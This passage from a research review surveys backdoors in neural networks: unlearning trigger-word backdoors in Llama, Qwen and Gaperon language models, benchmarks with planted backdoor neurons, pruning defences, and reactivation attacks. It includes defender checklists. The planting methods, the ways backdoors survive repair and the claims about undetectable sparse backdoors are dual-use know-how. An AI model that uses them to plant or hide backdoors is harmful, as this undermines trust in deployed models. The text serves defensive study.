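If several backdoors depend on the same parts of a model, removing one might weaken the rest. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the language, two changed the mood of the text, two made the model write a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the examples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation.

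In the larger Llama model, unlearning the German trigger or either of the case triggers also suppressed the French one. Training on ordinary text alone left all the backdoors working, so simple forgetting can't explain the effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, survived the removal of the other kinds with success rates close to 100%, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language trigger removed the other. This agrees with Antoun and colleagues' finding that the French and German triggers shared features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in that model.

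To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on prompts with a given trigger. If $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $\ell$, the distance between two removals is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_\ell\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

The name stands for Cross Activation Shift Distance. A backdoor usually stopped working once removing another backdoor had caused changes close, by this measure, to those that removing it directly would cause. The average rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

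The measure ignores the direction of each change. If one removal moves a head's output by 1 and another moves it by 1 in the opposite direction, the distance for that head is zero. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that two backdoors share a mechanism. Some of the correlation is also unsurprising, since a model that no longer reacts to the French trigger will have similar activations on French-triggered prompts regardless of how it stopped reacting.

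The triggers' common form may matter more, because a model that has learned to ignore one group of three strange words may have learned to ignore strange words in general. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this. A test with triggers of different lengths and kinds would show how far the effect extends.

They propose that developers plant known backdoors and then unlearn them, in the hope of removing unknown ones as well. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues built a defence on a similar idea after observing that deliberately planted backdoors and existing ones cluster together in a model's representations.

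Results from classifiers are less encouraging. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), researchers generated substitute triggers for image classifiers and trained the networks to label images containing them correctly. For the BadNets patch, WaNet and a blended attack on CIFAR-10, the substitutes still worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor occupying a broad set of directions, so that blocking one leaves others available. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that in text classifiers, unlearning by raising the loss on triggered examples can redirect the trigger to a different class. Measuring the attack success rate only for the original target would miss this.

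### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and treats each one as a token, so a patch trigger may occupy a single token. Researchers have published few neuron-level measurements of backdoors in these models, and apparently no head-level ones like those for Llama. *PASTA* (2026), which introduces an attack, applied adversarial neuron pruning to the MLP neurons of a small vision transformer. Clean accuracy and attack success fell together, which suggests that they depend on some of the same neurons.

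*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), an older study, supports the same conclusion. Pruning the least active neurons stopped a backdoor only after half of the output neurons in the feed-forward layers were gone. The trigger was about as simple as possible, a single value in one column. Pruning the attention layers as well doubled the loss of clean accuracy, presumably because the model didn't need attention to recognise a trigger in one column.

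Both studies used pruning methods developed for convolutional networks, and Yang and colleagues note that most existing defences don't transfer well to transformers. The methods may have chosen the wrong neurons, or the backdoors may lie along directions that don't correspond to any small set of neurons. Pruning by TAC, with the trigger known, would help distinguish these explanations. If removing a few neurons this way stopped the backdoor, the earlier methods had ranked the neurons poorly. If TAC pruning also had to remove half the neurons, the natural next step would be to search for directions in the residual stream.

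## Tests with known answers: do defences find the right neurons?

A repair can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by ruining the whole network, so a lower ASR doesn't prove that the defence found the backdoor neurons. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in ChatGLM, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews. Fine-tuning the neurons that one method selected could lower the ASR from 99.7% to zero, but clean accuracy then fell to zero too.

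A defence may also remove many neurons unrelated to the backdoor, as Liu and colleagues probably did when they pruned 68% to 82% of a layer.

The defence may instead disable only one part of a longer chain of neurons and leave the rest intact. This probably happened in the networks where Iwahana and colleagues saw pruned backdoors return during fine-tuning.

### Networks with planted backdoor neurons

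To learn whether a defence picks the right neurons, researchers need networks for which they already know the answer. Xiao and colleagues built 1,654 of them. They started with clean networks of four designs (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or German traffic signs, and planted each backdoor as follows:

1. Rank the neurons in every layer by how much removing each one changes the output on clean images of the target class.
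2. Choose a group of neurons from the ranking in every layer. The group contains either one or two neurons per layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer.
3. Plant the backdoor in the group. For three of the four attacks, this means fine-tuning only the group and the part of the network that produces the class scores. For the fourth, called SRA, it means training a small separate network and swapping it in for the group, with its connections to the other neurons cut.
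4. Set the group's outputs to zero, and keep the network only if the ASR falls by more than 50 percentage points.

The groups cover the whole ranking, from the neurons that matter most for clean images to those that matter least. The researchers tried 55 groups for each combination of network, dataset and attack, and 63% of the 2,640 attempts passed the last step. In some of the rejected networks, the backdoor may have formed in the part that produces the class scores, which the researchers had also trained. The pass rate was 71% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues think a network with more classes has fewer redundant neurons, which fits the spare-capacity explanation.

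Planting larger groups of neurons lowered clean accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored VGG-13 networks averaged 91.5% with one or two planted neurons per layer and 62.7% with 20% of each layer. The planting method probably causes much of this loss. SRA takes the planted neurons away from the clean task, so a larger group leaves less of the network to classify clean images. The loss is therefore weak evidence for the argument from stealth, which relies on users noticing larger backdoors. The distributed backdoor that Xu and Koffas built kept clean accuracy above 93%.

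### Six methods and one score

Xiao and colleagues tested six ways of locating the planted neurons. Four come from defences covered earlier: Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP). The other two come from software engineering, where engineers use them to find ordinary faults. Deepmufl makes many slightly altered copies of a network and scores neurons by how the copies perform in tests. SLICER picks the neurons that contribute least to the answers on clean images.

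To score a method, the researchers compared the set $L$ of neurons it named with the set $S$ of planted ones:

$$\mathrm{WJI} = \frac{|S|\sum_{i\in S\cap L} r_i}{|S\cup L|}$$

WJI stands for weighted Jaccard index, and $r_i$ is planted neuron $i$'s share of the planted group's total contribution to the response to the trigger. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose there are four planted neurons with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A method flags the first two, along with two neurons that were not planted. The shares it found add up to 0.7, and the planted and flagged sets together contain six neurons, so the score is 4 × 0.7 / 6, or 47%. If it had found the last two planted neurons instead, the score would be 4 × 0.3 / 6, or 20%.

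The score is strict because each wrong choice both misses a planted neuron and adds one that was not planted. If the shares are equal and the method selects as many neurons as were planted, finding half of the planted neurons scores only 33%. The last row of this table estimates the score for choosing neurons at random, which is above zero. The other rows are averages over the four designs on CIFAR-10.

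| Method | One or two planted per layer | 5% of each layer | 10% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% | 7.2% |
| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| ANP | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 36.1% |
| CLP | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% | 41.8% |
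| Random choice | below 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% | |

The six methods average 17.64%. If the shares were equal and a method named the right number of neurons, it would get that score by finding 30% of the planted neurons.

CLP did very well on the smallest backdoors and much worse on larger ones, as expected, since it looks for channels with unusually strong responses. In an extra test on VGG-13 with the style-changing attack DFST, CLP's score fell from 77.3% for the smallest groups to 3.4% for groups of 5%, barely better than chance.

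### What pruning the named neurons did

Xiao and colleagues then pruned the neurons that each method had named. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the ASR by 39.54 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 15.29. Methods that located the neurons better usually repaired the network better too. Pruning lowered the ASR by 85 points on average with ANP's choices and by 4 points with Fine-Pruning's. But some repairs worked much better than the overlap would suggest:

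| Neurons removed | Network and planted share | Overlap | Fall in ASR | Fall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP's choice | VGG-16, 10% of each layer | 39.6% | 99.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Exactly the planted neurons | VGG-16, 10% of each layer | 100% | 91.8 points | 20.3 points |
| Deepmufl's choice | ResNet-34, 20% of each layer | 11.2% | 58.5 points | 56.5 points |
| Neural Cleanse's choice | VGG-13, one or two per layer | 21.0% | 84.8 points | 0.8 points |

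ANP missed many of the planted neurons, yet pruning the neurons it selected lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than pruning exactly the planted ones. The backdoor also needs neurons outside the planted group, which carry the image's information through the network. On traffic signs, switching off all neurons outside the planted group lowered the ASR by an average of 71 points for the three attacks that use poisoned data.

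Deepmufl's overlap on ResNet-34 was no better than chance. The ASR fell because the network had almost stopped working, with a clean accuracy of about 13% on a ten-class task.

Fine-tuning the neurons that Neural Cleanse prunes, instead of removing them, lowered the attack success rate by only 1.6 points. Xiao and colleagues explain that pruning blocked the signal in one layer but left the backdoor neurons in other layers intact. Those neurons could become a threat again if someone reused their layers in another network.

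Pruning was often a poor repair, even when the planted neurons were known exactly. It lowered clean accuracy by 13 points on average when the planted neurons made up 5% of each layer, and by 46 points when they made up 20%, so the network must have used many of the same neurons for clean inputs. Fine-tuning only the planted neurons on clean images worked much better. It lowered the ASR by 90 to 95 points and raised clean accuracy by one or two.

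### Is the test fair?

Xiao and colleagues assume that a specific set of neurons is mainly responsible for a backdoor, and they justify this partly with the argument from stealth. They then build networks in which the assumption holds and discard those in which it fails. Researchers can therefore use the database to test whether a method finds a backdoor in known neurons, but not as evidence that ordinary backdoors are concentrated.

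The planting also puts some methods at a disadvantage. Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are inactive on clean images, but many of the planted neurons are active on them. Every layer contained planted neurons, but Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse searched only the second-to-last layer. Neither could therefore have come close to 100%.

The other four methods had to select exactly as many neurons in each layer as the researchers had planted there. This requirement uses information that a real defender lacks, but it can also lower the methods' scores. Suppose ten of a group's 100 planted neurons account for 90% of the response. A method that found those ten and then had to select 90 more, all wrong, would score 0.9 × 100 / 190, or 47%.

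Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to ordinary backdoors. A VGG-13 with a planted backdoor and one that had learned the same backdoor in the usual way showed similar relative changes in the neurons' responses to the trigger and in their weights. Fine-Pruning also did badly on the ordinary backdoors in Xu and Koffas's comparison.

But the way a backdoor gets into a network affects the scores. On ResNet-18, ANP's overlap was about 22 points lower for SRA than for a BadNets patch. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods for detecting whether a language model has a backdoor. These methods are accurate on standard benchmarks, so the researchers tested whether they remain accurate when the backdoors are planted in different ways.

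Iwahana and colleagues used ordinary backdoored networks instead of planting backdoors in chosen neurons. They ranked the neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC) and measured how many of the top neurons each defence also picked. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) found many of them on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but few on Tiny ImageNet. This test has a different weakness, since the backdoor may not depend on every neuron with a high TAC.

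The low scores in the planted networks are good evidence that these methods can miss a backdoor even when it sits in a known set of neurons, but a poor estimate of how often they would miss an ordinary backdoor.

### How researchers usually test defences

Most published tests of defences don't check the neurons, and many are narrow in other ways. The 2025 review *SoK* covers 183 defences. Researchers tested over 73% of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 42% of the papers did not consider an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

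Clean accuracy is also missing from many papers. In the AI conferences, about 65% of the defences were reported with an ASR but only 48% with clean accuracy. In the security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. This matters because a defence can lower the ASR while ruining the model's accuracy. In the reviewers' own experiments on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the defence AIBD brought the average ASR to 0.0%, but clean accuracy was 3.5%. The reviewers ran every defence with its default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

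The reviewers also repeated one experiment ten times, with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied a lot for more than half of them. A single run with a low ASR may therefore be partly luck.

### The clean data a defender uses

Almost every method for finding or repairing backdoor neurons needs clean images. Researchers usually take them from the same source as the training data, but a real defender may have to use whatever is available. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences with five sets of clean images, each 5% of the size of the training set. One set came from the training data itself. The table shows clean accuracy after repair with the other four, for a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM is the fine-tuning method that targets large weights.

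| Clean images | ANP | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside before training | 89.0% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| With altered brightness | 86.9% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Made by a generative model | 88.4% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Taken from ImageNet | 82.7% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3.2% in all 12 cases, so a defender who looked only at the ASR would see almost no difference between them. The damage was worse on Tiny ImageNet, where FT-SAM with generated images brought the ASR close to zero but left clean accuracy at 15.4%.

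ANP lost less accuracy than the two fine-tuning methods when the images came from ImageNet, perhaps because pruning leaves most of the weights unchanged. But ANP uses its clean images to identify unnecessary neurons. If those images differ from the network's inputs in use, ANP may remove neurons the network needs for normal inputs. This is a guess, because Wei and colleagues measured accuracy and not which neurons ANP removed.

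Images from the training set preserved accuracy best, but plain fine-tuning on them worked poorly against a blended attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their starting point, which helps remove the backdoor. As a compromise, they adjusted outside images slightly until the backdoored network classified them more confidently. With ImageNet pictures, this raised clean accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%, and the ASR stayed near 1%.

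### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Researchers normally measure the attack success rate (ASR) with the attacker's trigger, but other patterns may activate the same backdoor. In March 2026, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* described networks in which two repair methods had cut the known trigger's success rate to about chance level or slightly above. Other patterns still produced the target class on most images.

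The researchers fitted each pattern to one particular image and don't report running the same search on networks without a backdoor. Small fitted changes can fool ordinary networks too, so some of these patterns may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The researchers made this less likely by favouring patterns that moved the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. But without results from networks that have no backdoor, we can't tell how much of the success is due to the backdoor.

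Two studies from 2024 also conclude that backdoors can survive a repair. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* reports that the original backdoors still exist in networks repaired by existing methods, even though the attack success rate on those networks is low. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* describes an attack that reactivates a backdoor by querying the repaired network, without access to its weights.

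### Few does not mean findable

Backdoor neurons can be hard to find even when there are only a few. If two neurons in ResNet-18 carry the backdoor, a defender has to find them among about 11.6 million possible pairs, and removing the right pair may have the same effect on clean images as removing many of the wrong ones.

Narcissus and Adap-Blend show that practical methods can miss separable backdoor neurons, and there is also a theoretical limit. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved that, under standard hardness assumptions, an attacker can plant sparse changes in a network's weights that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from harmless noise. So even when a backdoor is known to use few neurons, a defender may have no practical way to find them.

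### What to check after pruning

After pruning a network, a defender should first compare each class's clean accuracy with its value before pruning, because the overall figure can hide the loss of a whole class. This requires enough images of every class. One additional error lowers a class's accuracy by 2 points when 500 images are split evenly among ten classes, and by 20 points when they are split among 100.

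The defender should also measure the ASR with several triggers. Without the original trigger, the defender has to reconstruct candidates for more than one target class, then search again after pruning, because new patterns may work where the old ones fail. Running the same search on a clean network of the same design shows how often the search succeeds when there is no backdoor. Recording how many triggered images get the correct label also helps. If the defender plans to fine-tune the network, these tests should come afterwards, because fine-tuning can bring back a pruned backdoor.

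Finally, the defender should take a copy of the unpruned network and remove the same number of neurons at random from the same layers. The defender should repeat this with several random sets, because a single set might include a neuron that the whole network depends on. Suppose pruning 400 chosen neurons lowers the ASR from 100% to 20%. If random sets of 400 lower it to 30% on average, the choice of neurons hardly mattered. If they leave it at 98%, the chosen neurons probably mattered to the backdoor. This comparison is most important when a defence removes a large part of a layer. Removing two random neurons would almost certainly not stop an attack on ResNet-18, so Zheng and colleagues' lowest counts are convincing without it.
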